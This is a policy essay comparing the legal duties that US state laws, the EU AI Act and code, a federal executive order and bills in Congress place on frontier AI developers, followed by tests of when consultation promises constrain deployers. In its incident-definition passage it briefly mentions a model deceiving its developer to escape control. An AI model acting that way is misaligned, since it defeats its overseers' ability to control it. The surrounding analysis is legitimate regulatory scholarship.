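Suppose an AI company has a rule about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It won't release such a model until outside experts have spent a month trying to get past its filters. A law could treat that rule in four ways.

- Under a duty to publish, the company must reveal the rule, but it may still release the model after a week.
- Under a duty to follow its published framework, the company risks a fine if it releases the model after a week, unless it has already changed "a month" to "a week".
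- Under a duty to meet an outside standard, the company can't make that change, because a legislature or regulator chose the month.
- Under a duty to get approval, the company must wait for a regulator's agreement even after the month is over.

Publishing a safety framework gives notice of a company's rules, which has some force because employees, journalists and investors can compare those rules with what the company does. A legal duty to follow the framework makes the rules binding, but the company can rewrite them. Requiring approval goes furthest because the company then needs the regulator's consent for the release.

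### California's duty to keep one's word

California's SB 53 imposes the first two duties. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025). The vetoed bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The new law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and protects model weights. But the law doesn't set those thresholds or prescribe any safeguards.

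Even so, the duty to comply is a real change. A late safety test, like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, could now bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding.

The drawback is that companies may promise less if the law holds them to their promises. The law firm Davis Polk warns that the duty to follow published practices creates "an additional source of compliance risk". Suppose a company's framework contains ten specific promises, and the company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It would average one breach every two years. If its lawyers replaced eight of the promises with statements that it will "consider appropriate measures", it would average one breach every ten years,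 although its models would be no safer. A competitor that never made specific promises faces little legal risk.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law is unclear on whether the company may act on the change before publishing it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Anthropic gave other reasons, but the law wouldn't have prevented it.

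The law does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company can't leave out a required topic or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework. It must also protect safety staff who report violations. Critics will usually learn about a weaker promise within a month, though perhaps after the company has released the model.

### How the state and European laws compare

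The American thresholds in the table apply to "large" developers, which have the most duties. The operations are the calculations used to train a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Code in use since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
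| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
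| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Main duties | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with a yearly audit | Publish, follow, and meet some outside standards |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody gets hurt, the developer usually has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke such behavior doesn't count. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may well have fallen outside the states' definition. Companies that have signed the European code must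 report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, within five days.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which imposed a substantive duty on developers not to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), does not contain the prohibition.

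Hochul's objection to the prohibition was fair, since nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable. But the prohibition's vagueness doesn't explain why the same amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Under the original bill, a developer could have paid up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for each later one, compared with $1 million and $3 million now. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the cut as bringing New York's law closer to California's.

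The new maximum for a first violation is small even for the smallest company with these duties:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue, or about ten minutes of sales. If keeping a promise would delay a product by a month and cost $300 million in profit, the fine alone gives the company almost no reason to wait. A lawsuit by the attorney general might still persuade it to wait by alarming customers and investors. A single release could also involve several violations, which could raise the total fine. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

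New York's law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a complete statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

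The law also creates a rule-writing office in the state's financial services department, and this provision may be more important. The office can require more reporting and publication, so the first duty could grow without another vote in the legislature. The law does not expressly let the office set safety standards.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Another weakness is that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its framework. To address this, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York's lawmakers had removed an auditing requirement from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

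The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that skips the audit can face the same fines as one that breaks its framework.

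The audit should make the duty to follow a framework much easier to enforce, since the attorney general would otherwise have to rely on whistleblowers or the company's own statements. But the auditor checks only whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. If a company promises to test each model for one day and does so, it passes. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report.

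The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The companies may have wanted competitors to face the same scrutiny, and they probably had little to fear from an audit of promises they wrote themselves.

### Europe's outside standards

The EU AI Act applies to models trained with a tenth of the computing power that triggers the American laws. Its safety rules are broad, so the accompanying code of practice sets out how a company can comply. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they choose to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must find another way to prove to regulators that it complies, and it may have to answer more requests for information, according to Kodama and Chen.

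Signatories still write their own frameworks, but the code sets some minimum requirements. They must protect their models from, at a minimum, insiders and outside attackers without state backing. That would limit changes like the one Anthropic made in May 2025, when it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, though a company could still argue about how sophisticated an insider it must stop. Signatories must also have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days.

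Under the code, a signatory may not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The European Commission can request that a company restrict or withdraw a model already on sale, and can fine it for refusing, but the company needs no approval before release. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so they have hardly been tested.

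### The federal government's "voluntary" framework

The US government had no comparable law in 2026, but it affected two major releases more directly than any state did. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and set up a way for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

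On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

On 26 June, while those models were still unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

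Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner made the full argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The order calls this cooperation voluntary, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as a requirement. Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as involuntary licensing in practice.

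The main reply is that the order created no licensing system and that the president couldn't lawfully create one without authority from Congress, as an article in Just Security argued four days before the export controls. That is a good answer to the claim that the order itself requires a license, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the Commerce Department acted under export law instead. A better objection is that one forced withdrawal and one requested delay are not much evidence of a system. The administration could answer the question by publishing the framework, which it reportedly finished in August. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

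These events show that a process described as voluntary can constrain a company when someone with power backs it. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the export controls raised p, the chance of a penalty, and made S, its size, much easier to imagine. OpenAI accepted a 12-day delay to its broad launch while a competitor's best models were off the market.

They don't show that the government used this power well. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models, so some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. It noted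 that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

A licensing law would normally give a company a published standard, a deadline and a right to appeal. The public would benefit too, because officials who can block a model without giving reasons can also approve one that way.

### Who could refuse a release under the bills in Congress

Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens before the government blocks a model. None would override stronger state laws.

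| Proposal | Power over a release | Other main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | The only one of the three built around prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

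The difference between requiring approval for each release and letting the regulator block releases matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish ten advanced models in a year and the regulator has time to examine six. If every release needs approval, companies must hold back the other four, even if they are harmless. If the regulator can only block releases, those four reach the public unexamined, even if one is dangerous. A deadline for approval decisions would limit the wait, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, the four unexamined models would still go on sale.

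The FRONTIER Act, at least in its original form, would also address weak promises. Under the July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), licensed outside reviewers would assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, while the Illinois audit covers only whether the company followed its framework. But without binding standards, reviewers could disagree about what "adequate" means, and companies would have a reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

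The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Any approval system could also face a constitutional challenge, since it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

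Dario Amodei's November essay, which announced Anthropic's delayed training run, also outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

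Several of these measures would apply before release, when existing American laws are weakest. California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a powerful model for its own research for months without publishing a report on it. The state gets only confidential summaries of the company's risk assessments, usually every three months. Approval before release wouldn't close that gap, but a compulsory wait or a power to block training could. Amodei argues for legislation because he thinks the whole industry needs to slow down at the most dangerous points, and a law can bind competitors, which one company's promise can't do.

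David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that regulation ends up serving the companies it covers instead of the public. The charge is usually that established companies ask for rules they can easily afford to keep out smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.04 percent for one with $50 billion.

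The charge is more convincing against some parts of the plan than others. Expensive assessments and testing could protect large companies, depending on where Congress sets the threshold. But a compulsory wait would first affect whichever company built a much stronger model, which could easily be Anthropic. The wait could still help Anthropic if competitors that later reached the same level had to wait as long, because they would find it harder to catch up.

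A rule can be good for the public even if a company supports it out of self-interest, as DuPont's support for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons showed. But that self-interest is a reason to examine who writes the standards and who appoints the evaluators. If Anthropic and its largest competitors effectively controlled both, the law would give them influence over their rivals' models as well as their own.

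## What signs show in advance that a consultation promise will constrain?

Before a law takes effect, anyone can check who writes the standards and who appoints the evaluators. They can also check in advance most of the features that mattered in contracts, environmental reviews and company policies. Someone offered a consultation promise can ask nine questions about its text and the promisor's record before accepting it.

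1. Does deployment wait? Changes are cheaper before a system is running, and a deployer that has to wait loses money by dragging out the talks. A wait before purchase is worth more than a wait before launch.
2. Who decides in a deadlock? If the deployer does, it can sit through every meeting and then do what it planned.
3. Can the consulted party enforce the promise, and with what remedy? An order to hold a missed meeting costs the deployer an afternoon. An order to switch the system off until the meeting has taken place costs whatever the system was earning.
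4. Can outsiders see when the duty begins? A purchase contract has a date. Whether a tool "materially" affects jobs is a matter of judgment, and the deployer judges first.
5. Are real alternatives still open? A company that has already paid for a system it can't resell has little left to save by dropping it. The cancellation terms in the vendor's contract are a good place to look.
6. Must the decider answer objections in writing? Someone then has to read them, and a judge or reporter can later compare the answers with what happened.
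7. Can the promisor amend the promise alone? If so, it may last only as long as it is cheap to keep.
8. Does the consulted party keep its outside power? A strike, a lawsuit or bad publicity raises the expected penalty in the earlier decision rule, so it matters what the party has to sign away to get its seat.
9. Has the process ever changed a decision? One example is informative if the decider wanted something, heard objections and gave it up at real cost.

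### Seven promises compared

In the table, "yes" always favors constraint. "No" in the row on written answers means the published terms or accounts mention no duty to answer in writing. For Anthropic, the consulted parties are its Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers. Factories in Bangladesh were already running when the Accord began, so two of the questions don't apply there.

| | Harvard memo | Politico contract | French works council | NEPA | Axon's board | Bangladesh Accord | Anthropic's policy |
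| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment waits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Someone else decides a deadlock | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Consulted party can enforce | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can see the trigger | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Alternatives are still open | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not applicable | Partly |
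| Objections get a written answer | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Promisor can't amend alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Outside power remains | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Process has changed a decision | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. Harvard could not amend its memo alone while the contract lasted, but the memo promises so little that Harvard would have little need to. Anthropic gets a "no" on enforcement because neither the trust nor a reviewer can sue over the policy, although California can seek a fine if the company breaks it. On amendment, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a lead author of the policy's rewrite, confirms that the company could always revise its commitments.

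Politico's management accepted the arbitrator's ruling, so the evidence that the promise constrained the company doesn't come from the union alone. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) includes a statement in which the chief executive and the editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would honor the contract. They also told staff that the company "must adapt quickly" to AI.

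In four of the six cases with a result (Politico, the French councils, NEPA and the Accord), the consultation process delayed a deployment or forced a change. In the other two, Axon bypassed its board over drones in schools, and Anthropic's current policy has not yet required a delay. Harvard's memo is not counted because it has never been in force. The two groups differ in whether deployment waits for the consultation, whether the consulted party can enforce the promise, and whether the promisor can amend it alone.

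Among these four cases, who settles a deadlock seems to matter most. At Politico and under the Accord, an arbitrator could apply a rule to the outcome, and those cases ended with two products shut down and a brand paying for repairs. French employers and American agencies keep the final say, and consultation with them has usually led to delay and some redesign.

Other questions were less useful. All seven consulted parties keep at least some outside power, if only because they can talk to the press. Axon's board had the best answer on open alternatives, but Axon still bypassed it. Neither Politico's contract nor the Accord is known to require written answers. The question about track record is partly circular, because the "yes" for Politico is the result the test is supposed to predict. Axon's board also had a good record by 2022, thanks to its advice on face recognition.

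So small a sample can't prove that any of the tests work. Suppose a worthless test gave four of the six cases a pass at random. It would pick exactly the right four once in 15 tries. With nine independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one would look perfect is

1 − (14/15)⁹ ≈ 46 percent.

The cases are not a random sample. They have unusually full public records, often because something dramatic happened, and anyone who scores a promise after learning how it turned out will tend to find signs that fit the outcome. The three best tests also overlap. All four promises that constrained someone rest on a contract or a statute, while Axon's and Anthropic's rest mainly on the company's own word. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether the wait, the remedy or the bar on amendment made the four promises effective.

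### When formal structures change conduct

Research on American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers far more organizations. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a national survey of 346 organizations to study when they created equal-opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules. She argued that employers can define compliance for themselves when a law is ambiguous, governs procedure more than results, and is weakly enforced. They then set up a visible office, which can pass for compliance whatever it achieves. Harvard's memo meets all three conditions.

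Edelman's data recorded when such structures appeared, not whether they changed who got hired. The same is true of her earlier study of 52 organizations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), which linked civil rights law to the spread of due process at work. In a study of 279 organizations, Dobbin and Sutton found that changes in the law led employers to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. Middle managers later stopped associating these departments with the law and justified them on purely economic grounds. An AI committee could similarly shift from protecting workers to speeding up adoption. But managers are also less likely to abolish a committee they think pays for itself.

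Studies that measured results are more encouraging about some structures. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) found that government compliance reviews, which changed firms' routines, had stronger and more lasting effects than lawsuits on moving women and minorities into management. In a separate study of 708 workplaces, Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly found the broadest gains where employers had made particular people responsible for diversity, for example through a task force or a full-time post. Training managers about bias did much less. A committee with a defined job and accountability for a result may therefore be worth having, even if it can't overrule anyone.

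Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) reviews research on the gap between organizations' formal commitments and their work. It distinguishes two kinds of "decoupling". In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. For example, a hospital might skip its promised meetings about scheduling software. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows the policy, but the policy does little for its stated goal. The hospital might hold every meeting but never change a shift. Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling more prevalent and more consequential.

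Most of the nine tests are better at detecting skipped meetings than useless ones. A court can order a hospital to consult, but it can't order the consultation to be worthwhile. The questions about deadlock, open alternatives and past decisions are more useful for detecting empty consultation. Bromley and Powell warned that means–ends decoupling leads to more complicated internal structures, constant reform and the diversion of resources from core goals. Anthropic's four revisions of its policy between February and July 2026 could be a sign of constant reform or of a company learning from experience, and the number of revisions alone doesn't show which.

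Stricter procedures may make this second problem worse. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses Frank Wijen's work on sustainability standards, where compliance and achievement can conflict. Detailed, uniform rules make it easier to see who complies but leave less room to adapt to local conditions. If a consultation clause required the same 40-page report for a spelling checker and a system that ranks job applicants, staff might finish both reports on schedule but have no time left to test the ranking system.

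*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) comes closest to testing when a company keeps its own promise. It covers US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves under a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

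These findings support asking whether outsiders can see a breach and how the promisor has behaved before. They also complicate the question about outside power, since a promise made under threat may be less reliable than one made freely. Part of that difference may be due to selection, because companies that volunteer may have intended to improve anyway. For a union, the findings imply a need to keep watching after it has won the promise. AI companies differ from the facilities in the study because an outside evaluator who sees one developer's confidential figures may know little about its competitors. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

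### How the signs mislead

Consultation can constrain managers without leaving a record. Suppose a bank's managers consider 20 AI tools in a year. They expect the works council to fight five of them over monitoring, so they drop those five at the planning stage. The council hears about the other 15 and objects to none. Anyone reading its minutes would think the council was useless, even though it had kept the bank from adopting a quarter of the tools.

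A company can also create a false record of listening by first proposing more than it wants. For example, a hospital that wants software to score each ward might propose scoring each nurse by the minute, then settle for ward scores after two meetings. It could then cite the change as evidence that the consultation influenced its decision.

Strong clauses may appear to work because strong parties win them. A union that can shut a port might keep automation out even without a contract term, while a union with few active members gets a discussion forum and loses its disputes. But workers with real power sometimes get only a consultation promise on AI. Technology workers at The New York Times struck for eight days, and their contract created a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections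 from employer-pushed AI*. The committee meets twice a year if the union asks. The workers may have accepted this because they cared more about other terms.

Delay can also be mistaken for constraint. A researcher who visited Infopro during the first court-ordered suspension might have wrongly concluded that the works councils had won a lasting victory.

Finally, companies can imitate these signs once people start looking for them. Written answers are the easiest to fake, because a company can send every objector the same polite reply. A standstill long enough to cost money is harder to fake, and giving an outsider the final decision is harder still. Someone comparing two promises should therefore give more weight to terms that would hurt a company with no intention of listening.

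### What a good study would compare

A useful study would compare similar workplaces whose clauses differ in one feature. A union federation could recruit several hundred local branches that are about to bargain and randomly assign half to propose consultation with a standstill and half consultation alone. The researchers would compare the two groups as assigned, including branches that failed to win the clause. If they looked only at successful branches, they would again be comparing strong unions with weak ones.

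The study would also need to record what each employer intended before the employer knew the union's views. Vendor quotes and internal budgets would be better evidence than a plan written for the researchers, which an employer could exaggerate. Two years later, the researchers would check which systems were running, with which settings, and what had happened to the workers and customers. They would count abandoned projects as well as installed systems.

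The sample would have to be large. Suppose employers install 60 percent of planned systems unchanged under consultation alone, and a standstill would cut that to 45 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study would need

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

workplaces in each group, with one planned system apiece. If many branches failed to win the standstill, it would need more.

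Laws that apply only to firms above a certain size, as in Finland, allow an easier comparison between firms on either side of the threshold. In France, many legal duties begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that firms bunch just below that number. Firms that avoid growing to escape regulation may also treat a works council differently, so a simple comparison there would be misleading.

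### Rewriting the Harvard memorandum

Harvard's memo fails most of the tests, which makes it a good text to rewrite. Other universities' agreements also go no further than discussion. Oregon State University and its faculty union created a joint committee to discuss generative AI, according to AAUP. Under one contract quoted in AFT's *AI Toolkit* (2026), the university "may also consider" guidelines proposed by a committee.

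The version below would still let Harvard adopt most AI systems over the union's objections. Its disclosure term is based on a contract article by the education union ISEA (2026), which defines transparency as open disclosure of how an AI system works, how it reaches decisions and what data it uses.

| Redrafted term | What it would cost Harvard |
| --- | --- |
| Harvard will give the union 60 days' written notice before it signs a contract for an AI system that will assign, monitor, evaluate or perform members' work. If there is no contract, the notice will come 60 days before first use. | Someone must keep track of purchases in every school and department. Harvard will miss a few, and each could lead to a grievance. |
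| Harvard will not sign or begin use during those 60 days, except for a trial of up to 30 days with volunteers, whose results it will not use to judge anyone. | About a sixth of the first year's gain, or roughly $50,000 for a system that saves $300,000 a year. |
| With the notice, Harvard will disclose how the system works, how it reaches decisions, what data it uses and its known errors, and will let the union test it. | Some vendors will refuse or charge more. A bad test could also end a purchase that Harvard wanted to make. |
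| Harvard will answer each written objection, with reasons, before it decides. | A few days of staff time. The answers could become evidence in a later dispute. |
| If talks fail, Harvard decides. But no member will lose a job, an appointment or pay through a decision that a named person has not reviewed and made. An arbitrator will settle disputes over this rule. | The final say over a small group of uses, and the time of the people who review those decisions. |
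| An arbitrator may suspend a system that Harvard introduced in breach of these terms until Harvard has complied. | Nothing if Harvard follows the procedure. If it doesn't, it might have to withdraw a grading tool in the middle of a semester. |
| Both sides must agree to any amendment, and the union gives up no right to bargain under federal law. | The argument that the union has waived its right to bargain over AI, and possibly some bargaining that Harvard now hopes to avoid. |

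If Harvard would accept only two of these changes, the union should probably ask for the wait before signing and the arbitrator's power to suspend a system. Harvard could ignore the wait and apologize later if the arbitrator had no power to suspend. The union would still lose most disagreements with both changes in place, but it would hear about a system while Harvard could still decline to buy it.

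Harvard could fairly object that "perform members' work" is too broad, since it might cover a tool that drafts an email. AFT reports that the University of Michigan's contract with its librarians, archivists and curators leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work to their own professional judgment. Harvard could adopt this simpler rule for tools that only assist employees and limit the 60-day procedure to systems that managers use on employees or in place of them. That would reduce the paperwork but also give up some control over how teaching assistants grade.

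The redraft leaves out the change that would be hardest for Harvard to accept, an exception to the no-strike clause. Gibson's *Graduate Student Workers End Strike* reports that the graduate union struck in the spring of 2026. The union began another strike in late October, so it is able to stop work. Harvard would be very unlikely to agree to strikes over software in the middle of a contract. It might accept the narrower exception the dockworkers have, because here that would allow a strike only if Harvard defied an arbitrator's order.

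A new clause has no track record, however it is worded. The two sides could start one by publishing a yearly list of the systems Harvard proposed, showing the original plan for each beside what Harvard installed.
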